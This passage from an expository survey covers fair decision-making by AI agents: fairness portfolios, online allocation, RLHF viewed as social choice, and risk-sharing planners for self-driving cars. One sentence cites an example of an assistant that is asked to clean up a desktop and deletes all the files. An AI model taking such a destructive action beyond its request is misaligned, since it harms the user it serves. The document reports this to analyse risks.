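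They tested this on a maintenance problem in which a few machines wear out and a limited crew can replace them. The machines might serve different regions, whose customers all want reliable service. With five machines and one set of costs, the best possible Gini score was 13.77. An agent trained only on the average reached 13.28, and random choices reached 8.95. Replacing each machine in strict rotation reached 11.87, presumably because it replaces some machines too early and others too late.

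Real people are rarely interchangeable. If one driver lives far from the busy districts or one patient responds badly to a drug, swapping that person with another changes the total, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also covers only expected returns, so one person may still fare very badly in a particular run.

### A small set of policies

A designer who can't settle on an exponent can use a portfolio, a short list of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every rule in a family. Kim and colleagues compute portfolios for the power means from maximin to the sum, for either order. A portfolio with factor 0.9 contains, for every exponent p in that range, a policy that achieves at least 90% of the best possible score for that exponent.

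Their algorithm starts with an exponent so negative that the power mean is almost the minimum. For four people and a factor of 0.9, this exponent is about −13, and the mean is at most 1.11 times the lowest utility. The best policy for that exponent is therefore also good enough for every lower one. The algorithm then searches upwards for an exponent up to which this policy is still good enough, adds the best policy for that exponent, and repeats the search from there until the exponent reaches 1.

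The five policies are an easy case because Lottery alone achieves at least 93.75% of the best score under every power mean. Ex ante, it gives everyone an expected utility of 0.75, so it scores 0.75 at every exponent. Cheaper Single has the highest average, 0.8, and no policy can score above that at any exponent.

Kim and colleagues found that a few policies were also enough in larger problems. The table gives the worst ratio over all exponents.

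| Problem | Portfolio size | Worst ratio | Optimisation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods | 2 | 0.904 | 9 |
| | 4 | 0.998 | 43 |
| Health calls to mothers in India | 1 | 0.924 | 2 |
| | 7 | 1.000 | 69 |
| Taxi with four routes | 3 | 0.97 | 44 |
| | 10 | 0.99 | 144 |

A version that needs less computation solves only one problem per policy and does slightly worse in most cases. With seven policies for the health programme, it reached a ratio of 0.990 after 7 optimisations instead of 69. These ratios compare a portfolio with the best of a fixed set of policies that Kim and colleagues had already trained, so a better policy could exist outside the set even when the ratio is 1.000. Their bound on portfolio size grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, and they assume that no reward is zero.

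Officials still have to choose a policy, but with such a list they can compare what each one does for particular groups instead of debating an exponent. One portfolio for the health programme had three policies, with charts showing how each affected people of different ages and levels of education.

In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies*, Siddique and colleagues train a single network that takes the Gini weights as an input, so changing them doesn't require retraining. The network had higher Gini scores than three existing methods in wildlife conservation, resource gathering and advertising for seven products. Siddique and colleagues search only among policies that are best for some weighted sum, and argue that these always include one that is best for the Gini function. That holds ex ante if the agent may randomise, since a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each user an expected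 5. Ex post, with weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other, the toss scores only 2. If (4, 4) is also available, it scores 4 and is the best option, but it is not best for any weighted sum.

### Deciding before everyone has arrived

An agent often has to help one person before it knows who will come next. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) study an agent that divides one unit of a resource among n people who arrive in turn. The agent knows the probability distribution of each person's benefit per unit in advance, but learns the actual value only when that person arrives, and must immediately decide how much to give them. They compare the agent's score with that of a "prophet" who sees all the benefits beforehand. The table gives the share of the prophet's score that the best method can guarantee.

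| Exponent p | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | At least 0.19 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Below 0, towards maximin | 1/2 | 1/n |

The geometric mean is a special case because equal shares maximise it whatever the benefits turn out to be, so knowing the future doesn't help. With a negative exponent, the ex post optimum gives more of the resource to people who benefit less from each unit, but the agent can't know whether someone who needs even more is still to come. With 100 people, it can guarantee only 1% of the score of a prophet who knows the future, and it could get that by giving everyone an equal share. Under the ex ante objective, the agent can make up for a poor result in one episode with a better one in another.

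That advantage depends on knowing the distributions. Dütting and colleagues prove that if the agent has to learn them from samples and the exponent is negative, no finite number of samples guarantees more than 1/n of the prophet's score, even ex ante. They construct n situations that look almost identical in the data, each with a different person who needs nearly the whole resource. For exponents from 0 up to 1, a number of samples per person proportional to n log n is enough for a guarantee that doesn't shrink as n grows. But the proven guarantee is only about 0.18% of the prophet's score, which is worse than equal shares for groups smaller than about 550.

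In Barak and Talgam-Cohen's clinic problem, the ex ante order has a smaller advantage when homes are spread over a flat map than when they lie along a road. For the flat map, they give a rule that removes the incentive to lie and keeps the largest expected journey within 1.598 times the minimum, whereas no such rule can keep the expected largest journey below 1.605 times the minimum. As the number of dimensions grows, both figures approach 2, the factor achieved by building the clinic next to one person chosen in advance.

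### Noisy estimates

An ordinary agent loses little when an estimation error makes it choose the wrong one of two nearly equal actions. Ding and colleagues point out that with reward vectors, two actions can have nearly the same score but very different effects on people. In their experiments, noisy estimates seriously disrupted learning. The scalarisation was a threshold, so a tiny error could make an unacceptable action look acceptable.

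Smooth welfare functions have a similar problem. Returns of (4, 1) and (1, 4) have the same geometric mean, so a tiny error decides which one the agent expects and uses to update its estimates for earlier states. The difference can matter a lot in those states, for instance if the first user has already received 10. This also undermines Fan and colleagues' proof that Welfare Q-Learning converges. The proof relies on a lemma that one update always brings two different tables of estimates closer together. However, two tables that differ by only 0.01 near such a tie can select different returns, one (4, 1) and the other (1, 4), and the update then moves the tables further apart.

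Maximin is especially sensitive to noise. Suppose 100 people all have a true expected return of 10, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. A maximin agent will divert resources to whoever happens to have that estimate, and to somebody else after the next batch of data. Collecting 100 times as much data raises the lowest estimate to about 9.75. Even that much data may not be enough for rare, severe harms, because a million simulated episodes have a 37% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million death.

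## Language models trained on the preferences of many people

To maximise a welfare function, an agent needs a reward for each person, which developers of language models rarely have. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers pool these choices, fit a single reward model to them, and train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Pooling the choices implicitly decides how one rater's interests weigh against another's.

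### From comparisons to a Borda count

The reward model gives each answer a number r. In the standard version, called the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training adjusts the rewards so that these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 60% of raters pick A over B, the fit is best when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

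With three or more answers, one number per answer usually can't reproduce every percentage. But at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so the rewards rank the answers by their actual average win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer's actual average win rate is its Borda score. The result is exact if the developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any number.

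Suppose a chatbot can give a short or a full answer to a question about a painkiller. The short answer is slightly more convenient for 60% of people. The other 40% take a second drug that makes the painkiller dangerous, and only the full answer warns them. The short answer has a utility of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, while the full answer has a utility of 0.9 for the first group and 1 for the second. If all raters pick the answer that is better for themselves, the short answer wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, although its average utility is 0.6 and the full answer's is 0.94.

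Now add a clumsier wording of the full answer, worth 0.85 to the first group and 0.95 to the second.

| Answer | Average utility | Borda score with two answers | Borda score with three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full | 0.94 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Full, clumsy wording | 0.89 | – | 0.2 |

The full answer now ranks first because it wins every comparison with the clumsy one, even though nobody's utility from the short or the full answer has changed. The clumsy answer ranks last, although it is nearly as good for everyone as the full one.

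Further training can turn a small gap in reward into a large gap in behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how hard the developers optimise. If the model is equally likely to give the short or the full answer before this training, and the raters compared only those two, it gives the short one 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 10.

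### What the comparisons hide

The same choices could have come from a population in which the majority had more at stake. Suppose the short answer saved the lives of the 60%, who get a utility of 1 from it and 0 from the full answer, while the other 40% get 0.9 from the short answer and 1 from the full one. The short answer would again win 60% of comparisons, but its average utility would be 0.96, compared with 0.4 for the full answer. No method that uses only the pooled choices can distinguish the two populations.

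Real raters are less reliable, and their mistakes give some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose the probability that a rater picks one answer over another is 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)), where d is the difference in utility to that rater and a higher η means more reliable choices. In the original example, the short answer wins 44% of comparisons when η is 10, because the 60% who prefer it often pick the full answer by mistake and the 40% who prefer the full answer almost never pick the short one. When η is 20, the short answer wins 53%, so more reliable raters make the dangerous answer win. Halpern and colleagues explain that unreliable choices still can't, in general, identify the answer with the highest average utility, because the probability of picking an answer isn't proportional to the difference in utility.

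If each rater answers a question only once, a population of indifferent people and one evenly divided between strong opposing preferences will both split evenly. If raters answer the same question twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong preferences will almost always repeat their choice. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then maximise any social welfare function, but would need to record which choices came from the same person.

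Some developers replace the raters' choices with the majority's choice before training, which removes the minority's choices from the data. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

### Broken axioms and their repairs

The clumsy wording changed the ranking of two other answers, which violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies in the training data depends partly on chance in sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so that a group of near-copies counts roughly as one answer. Developers who use it have to decide how to measure the similarity of two answers. Its guarantee also assumes that raters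 are almost evenly split between near-copies, but in the example everyone prefers the better wording.

If every rater prefers answer A to answer B, A should get the higher reward, and a Borda count ensures that it does. But real reward models compute rewards from features of the answers, so changing one answer's reward also changes others. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that is linear in the features can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A.

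In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the cause with a single rater and three answers. In a numerical version of their example, each answer has two features, which the rater weights at 0.1 and 1.

| Answer | Features | Value to the rater | Reward with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |
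| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If the reward model's weight vector must have length 1, the best fit is very close to (1, 0). A differs greatly from the other two in the first feature, so getting those two comparisons right with confidence reduces the training error most. The model wrongly ranks C above B, but they are so similar that this adds almost nothing to the error. With several raters, an explicit limit on the weights isn't necessary, because disagreement between raters already penalises large gaps between rewards.

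A bigger reward model doesn't always solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and, with suitable limits on the parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They restore unanimity for linear rewards by changing the data. The comparisons must cover all directions in the feature space evenly, and the distance between the two answers must be the same in every comparison. If the distances vary, unanimity can fail again. Developers can rescale the distances to make them equal, but this discards information about how much the answers differ. Real answers are also unlikely to cover a space with thousands of dimensions evenly.

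Even with such data, the reward model can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, because a rule that follows the majority has to switch completely when one group's share passes 50%. In the painkiller example, such a rule would always choose the short answer.

Richer features can make one problem worse by exposing circular preferences that no set of rewards can reproduce. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three answers that form Condorcet's circle, each beating the next by two votes to one. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair. A cruder model that can't distinguish some of the answers hides the circle but loses information about what people want. Dong and colleagues tested this trade-off on three sets of real preference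 data, including ratings of chatbot answers, and often found the lowest total error at an intermediate number of features.

### How much average utility can be lost

Breaking an axiom may lower average utility only slightly in practice, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss directly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility, in the worst case consistent with the raters' choices. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and raters choose with reliability η as above.

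According to Halpern and colleagues, when developers optimise the reward without limit, the worst-case distortion is at least about η for large η and grows no faster than η². No method that collects one comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

An example with a rarer danger shows how the loss can become so large. Suppose η is 20 and the short answer endangers only 1% of people, who get a utility of 0 from it and 1 from the full answer. The other 99% get 0.0011 from the short answer and 0 from the full one. They choose almost at random, picking the short answer 50.5% of the time. This is just enough to outvote the 1%, so the short answer wins even though the full answer's average utility is about nine times as high.

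The ratio of nine depends on where the utility scale starts. If everyone had one more unit of utility whichever answer they got, the averages would be 1.01 and 1.0011, and the same danger would look like a loss of under 1%. Distortion is therefore useful for comparing training methods on a fixed scale, but it is a poor measure of how serious the harm is.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the η/2 limit. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of all comparisons against any other policy's answers, rather than fitting rewards. If preferences form a circle, the policy mixes several answers. But if one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the unrestricted version always gives that answer. With fully reliable raters, it would give the short painkiller answer every time, so a method can have the best worst-case guarantee for average utility without protecting the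 40%.

### Maximin over groups of raters

If developers know which raters belong together, they can give each group its own reward model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use an algorithm to sort the data into groups and fit a reward model to each. They then train the language model to maximise the lowest group reward. They tested the method on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. With the painkiller utilities, the lowest value is 0 for the short answer and 0.9 for the full one, so the method would choose the full answer.

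Later work found practical problems with this method. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the minority's scores fall as its share of the data shrinks, so the method protects smaller minorities less. It proposes learning features that all groups share, so that the majority's data improves the estimate of what the minority wants. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

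Maximin also has a problem in principle, because it requires comparing levels of utility between groups, and people's choices between answers contain no information about those levels. The Bradley–Terry model fits only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards fits the data equally well. If 5 were added to the 40%'s rewards, they would be 5 for the short answer and 6 for the full one. The 60% would then have the lower reward for either answer, so the method would choose the short answer, which the 60% prefer. The designer has to fix the zero point some other way, for example by giving each group a reward of 0 for refusing to answer.

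### Welfare as a linear programme

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fix the zero point by measuring each person's welfare against a model that chooses between two answers at random. They assume a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. For each feature, they calculate how much more of it the model delivers than random choice would, on average across all the questions the model will face. They call this list of numbers the model's impact. To get a person's welfare, they multiply each number by her weight for that feature and add the results.

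The possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides, and total welfare is a linear function on it. Finding the best model is therefore a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. A designer can add a minimum welfare for every person without making the problem much harder. This has the same solution as maximising a weighted sum with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Setting the minimum as high as possible for everyone gives maximin.

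In the painkiller example, always giving the full answer raises average welfare by 0.17 compared with a coin toss, because 40% of people gain 0.5 each and 60% lose 0.05 each. If nobody may do worse than under random choice, the model has to toss a coin, since any other policy makes one group worse off. This rule prevents a tiny loss to some people by giving up a large gain for others. It sacrifices less welfare when the model faces many questions. Suppose half the questions are like the painkiller one, and on the other half the 60% have 1 at stake and the 40% have 0.1 at stake in the opposite direction. The model can then give each group its way on the questions it cares about more, and everyone gains an average of 0.225 per question compared with a coin toss.

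Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, when training and later use involve the same mix of questions, ordinary RLHF in their model has the same average effect on people as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. If raters choose reliably and each has the same influence on every question, this amounts to a random dictatorship, in which everyone has an equal chance of deciding. They calculated its cost from four sets of human choices:

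| Choices about | Welfare lost compared with the best total |
|---|---|
| Who gets a kidney | 15.7% |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

The data on language models came from 2,387 raters. RLHF, random dictatorship and even the rule that maximised total welfare each left some raters worse off than random choice did. Guaranteeing every rater a minimum level of welfare removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and a small number of raters accounted for most of that reduction.

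One advantage of random dictatorship over maximising the total is that nobody gains by lying about what they want. A method that counts the intensity of preferences gives people a reason to exaggerate it. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer intensities from people's choices instead of asking for them, but this gives someone who chooses consistently more weight than someone who hesitates, even when both have just as much at stake. The estimates are also rough. For the language model data, they predicted 74.5% of the choices left out of the fitting, so guaranteeing each rater a minimum protects only an approximation of what she wants.

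### One statement for a whole group

Sometimes a group needs a single text, such as a joint position on a disputed law. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's written opinion. They assume that the higher the probability this model assigns to a statement, the more the person agrees with it. They then build the group's statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

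Their first method draws a statement at random from the distribution that maximises the product of people's expected utilities. This lottery is in the "ex ante core", which means that no coalition can do better with its own share of the probability. For example, a coalition of 40% of the people could not use 40% of the probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. If 60% of people value only one statement and 40% value only another, the lottery picks them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With the painkiller utilities, it always picks the full answer, because the 60% lose so little. Blair and Larson confirmed the guarantee on a small artificial tree of possible statements, but the number of statements grows exponentially with length. If the method considers only some statements, the guarantee still holds relative to those, but the method may miss a statement that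 everybody would have liked much more.

Their second method searches for the single statement that is best for the least satisfied person. They tested it on three issues, using perplexity to measure how improbable each statement was under that person's model (lower is better).

| Method | Average perplexity for the least satisfied person |
|---|---|
| Search that keeps the four best partial statements | 2.87 |
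| Search that looks four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, run with the same small model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine drafts statements and improves them through critiques and votes. The comparison favours the new methods because they search for low perplexity and the Habermas Machine doesn't. A different model also wrote the original statements. The methods should be judged by whether people agree with the results, and the evidence that they do is weak. In data from 42 people who rated statements about abortion, the correlation between a statement's probability and a person's rating was fairly low, though it rose when the model was given more of the person's opinion. Blair and Larson sensibly recommend using the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

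### People who never rate anything

All these methods count only the people who supply preferences. If the 40% whom the painkiller endangers never rate an answer, every rater prefers the short answer. Changing a method to respect unanimity would then guarantee that this dangerous answer gets the higher reward. Maximin over groups doesn't help, because the endangered group has no reward model. The copyrighted stories that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about raise the same problem, since users may enjoy stories that harm writers who rate nothing.

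A related confusion arises in the kidney calculation, where welfare means the raters' satisfaction with decisions about other people's kidneys. Setting a minimum welfare therefore protects raters from decisions they dislike but doesn't protect patients from harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF already sets people's weights through the choice of raters, and they leave open who should choose them.

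Raters can consider other people. Someone who doesn't take the second drug may still prefer the answer with the warning if they know about the danger and care enough about it. A developer could instead add the missing people to the linear programme, which allows a minimum for anyone whose interests the designer can describe in terms of the features. This only works for harms that someone has foreseen. For the painkiller, the developer would need to ask pharmacists how often the missing warning causes injury and how bad the injuries are.

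Written principles are another way to represent absent people. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed, and how much difference Claude's help makes. Harms to society at large are generally worse than contained ones. These factors support giving the painkiller warning even if no rater asked for it.

These factors don't form a rule for distributing harm. Single and Lottery score the same on all of them, so they give no reason to hold a fair draw. They also have no weights for comparing Shared Fate's lower chance of harm with its larger number of victims. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a system built to allocate kidneys might need different guidance.

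OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) divides risks into three categories. One is misaligned goals, as when a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. This category describes how harm arises and doesn't determine who should bear it. The document also contains defaults that users and developers can override. Other people affected by an answer can't override them, so their protection depends on the rules that nobody in the conversation can change.

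Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so their results also apply to a reward model trained on comparisons that follow written principles. Such a model may score one answer below another that is more likely to cause harm, would cause more severe harm and would affect more people.

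## Sharing collision risk among road users

A self-driving car between a lorry and a cyclist has to choose its position in the lane. Moving towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk, while moving towards the lorry raises the risk to the car's passengers. Passengers tend to prefer a car that protects them first, which gives manufacturers a reason to build one. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) proposes a planner that combines several rival rules to share the risk more fairly.

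### From trajectories to risks

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds by varying the car's speed and sideways position, and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts them into four levels: physically impossible, on course for a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It scores the trajectories in the best level that has any.
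4. It follows the one with the lowest score until the next round.

The planner can still use a trajectory above the maximum acceptable risk as a last resort. If no trajectory is within that limit, it scores the remaining trajectories on risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The open preprint, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), gives the formulas. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, with a normal distribution around the likeliest path. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes someone's velocity. If A and B have masses mA and mB and collide at speeds vA and vB and an angle α, A's velocity changes by

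Δv = mB/(mA + mB) × √(vA² + vB² − 2vAvB cos α).

Curves fitted to American crash data convert this figure into the probability of a serious injury, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The calculation does not use age or gender. When a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by 94% of the closing speed and the car's by 6%.

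### Four terms in one score

Write Ri for the risk to person i, Hi for the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and n for the number of road users. The score has four terms:

- average risk, JB = (R1 + ... + Rn)/n
- inequality, JE, the average of |Ri − Rj| over all pairs of people
- greatest possible harm, JM = (max Hi)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- responsibility, JR = r1R1 + ... + rnRn, where ri is at least 0 and below 1.

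The planner minimises

wB JB + wE JE + wM JM − wB JR,

plus costs for comfort and travel time when the trajectory is valid. The last term gives less weight to people who caused the danger, such as a cyclist who rides where traffic law doesn't allow. Drivers always carry a little responsibility because heavy vehicles endanger others.

In the preprint's formula, the responsibility term can reward the car for endangering someone. With two road users, the average includes half of the cyclist's risk. If she is 60% responsible, the responsibility term subtracts 0.6 of her risk, so the score improves as her risk rises. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, divides the responsibility term by n, so her risk has a positive weight of 0.2 in these two terms.

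The table shows how average risk and inequality combine, assuming that nobody is responsible and the greatest possible harm is the same in every case. The risks are far higher than in normal driving.

| Trajectory | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | Average | Inequality | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.53 and 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
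| Wide pass | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.037 |
| Bad swerve | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.053 |

The close pass has the lower average risk, but the wide pass wins once inequality counts equally.

### Is the mixture coherent?

With equal weights, the bad swerve also scores better than the close pass, although it is worse for the car's passengers and no better for the cyclist. This is levelling down, and it violates ex ante Pareto. Raising the lowest risk by a small amount d adds d/n to the average but subtracts 2d/n from the inequality term, so the score improves whenever inequality has more than half the weight of average risk.

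Below that limit, the first two terms form a coherent rule, equivalent to a generalised Gini function of people's expected utilities. With weights of 0.53 and 0.12 and two road users, the higher risk counts about 2.7 times as much as the lower one. But accounting for responsibility can bring the problem back. With the same weights, increasing the danger to the person at lowest risk improves the score if that person is more than about 55% responsible.

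The third term is harder to defend. Geisslinger and colleagues call it the maximin principle and trace it to Rawls, but it depends only on the greatest harm a collision could do, however unlikely. It is therefore close to the "doubly maximin" rule, and Harsanyi's objection about refusing to fly to Chicago applies to it. Rawls himself didn't recommend maximin for everyday risks. Taken literally, the term would even count collisions that are practically impossible, because a normal distribution never falls to exactly zero.

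Geisslinger gives an example of the problem with using this term alone. One option is certain to cause two people harms of 0.6 and 0.5, and the other gives each a 50% chance of a harm of 1. The first option scores better on this term, although the second has lower and more equal risks. He uses such cases to argue for combining the principles, since each alone sometimes gives an answer that few people would accept.

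According to a summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context and that its principles can directly oppose each other. Opposing principles don't by themselves make the planner incoherent, because every rule that trades total harm against fairness has them. The complaint about context is stronger, at least for maximin. A weighted sum always ranks options consistently, but someone still has to explain why an improbable harm should get more weight than its probability justifies.

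The mixture also leaves out lotteries. Geisslinger rejects random choice because the car might then follow a trajectory with a worse score, but this can't happen when trajectories tie. Suppose one trajectory gives two cyclists risks of 0.02 and 0.12, and another swaps them. Ignoring the car's own risk, each trajectory scores 0.17 with equal weights. Tossing a coin between them would give each cyclist a risk of 0.07 and lower the score to 0.07. A planner designed to favor equal risks should therefore toss the coin, then keep the result rather than toss again a tenth of a second later. In practice this may matter little, since chance already decides which cyclist is riding where.

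### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights for illustration, and compared this mixed planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Since most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's risks were similar under the mixed and selfish planners, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks under the mixed one. The effect was weaker in the simulated accidents, where other road users as a whole suffered similar harm under both planners.

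The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. A driver behind the car would hit it rather than brake, so the test couldn't produce useful results about responsibility and omitted that term.

Geisslinger's thesis repeats the test with weights from a survey and with each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all accidents, counting the greatest possible harm to one road user as 1.

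| What the planner minimises | Harm to the car | Harm to pedestrians and cyclists | Harm to other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Inequality | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Mixture with survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| The car's own risk | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
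| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The mixture cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% compared with the selfish planner, but increased harm to people in other vehicles by about a third. Minimising average risk did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists, and slightly better overall. There were so few accidents that the differences between these two planners could easily be due to chance. Most of the protection seems to come from counting cyclists' risks at all, because the harm formula already reflects how badly a collision would hurt them. Minimising the greatest possible harm led to nearly as much total harm as ignoring risk, and to more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner.

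The maximum acceptable risk made more difference than the choice between the mixture and the plain average. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the mixture lowered total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A limit ten times stricter raised it to 12.73, probably because slowing down is dangerous when nobody else reacts. The limit applies to each two-second plan, so risk still accumulates over a journey. A car that stayed just under one in 100,000 for all 1,800 such periods in an hour would accumulate a risk of about 1.8%.

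### Weights from a survey

The survey weights come from 247 people, mostly men, with a strong bias towards Germany and people in their twenties. Each of nine questions offered two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the other no risk. The second gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. The average risk is 0.24 in both, so people have to choose between a more equal division of risk and a lower worst harm.

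On average, the answers implied weights of 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for greatest possible harm and 11.7% for inequality. Some mixture of the three fitted all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. This is good evidence that many people care about more than total harm, but weaker evidence for any particular weights, because the weights varied widely. Geisslinger accepts that their mean is a compromise rather than a consensus.

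The weights also don't transfer directly to traffic. Survey questions used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, whereas the car's average risk in the simulation was about 0.00003. The greatest possible harm doesn't shrink with probability, so the planner has to rescale it to keep it from outweighing the other terms. The survey didn't rescale it, so a weight of 35% means something different in the car.

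### Learning to drive within a risk budget

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the Munich planner's idea of risk in reinforcement learning. Their agent chooses a target speed and position, and conventional controllers carry out the movement. The agent maximises the usual driving reward while keeping its expected total "ethical risk" within a limit. Ethical risk combines collision probability and harm for all road users. During training, an algorithm raises the penalty on risk when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Because dangerous moments are rare, the agent also replays them more often. The agent was trained and tested on recordings of real traffic, and it reduced ethical risk compared with baseline methods while maintaining driving performance.

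With this approach, designers set a limit on risk instead of deciding how much safety to trade for speed. The limit applies to the expected total over a whole drive, with later risks discounted, so many safe minutes can offset one dangerous manoeuvre. The limit alone also doesn't prevent that manoeuvre from putting all its risk on one cyclist.

### Whose estimate of the risk?

Two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may have calculated that it has enough room, but the other driver doesn't know that. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore estimate each risk twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. The second estimate relies on a guess about how well that person can predict the car's movements. Their collective planner minimises the average of the two estimates.

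Across 683 scenarios, the collective planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner based only on the car's perspective. A planner based only on the others' perspectives did worst overall, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting the others better.

These figures are the planner's estimates of risk, not counts of injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers again followed fixed paths. In real traffic, a surprised driver may brake or swerve and cause a crash, which is a good reason to be predictable. In the simulation, surprise couldn't change how anyone drove. Part of the reported gain may therefore be less alarm, which designers should count separately from injury, as with other fears about risk.

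Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how severely a collision affects each side. That seems wrong, because the planner's formula gives a cyclist and a car very different changes in velocity. Their criticism does apply to differences in what road users know.

### Ranked rules

Designers can also rank a planner's aims instead of weighting them. A strict ranking with safety first would let the smallest reduction in collision risk override everything else, and the car might never move. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) avoids this by giving each rule a threshold below which risk counts as zero, so that lower-ranked rules can determine the choice. Designers also choose how to measure each risk, for example by its average or its worst case. Some rules can remain unranked against each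 other, and Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences are never circular.

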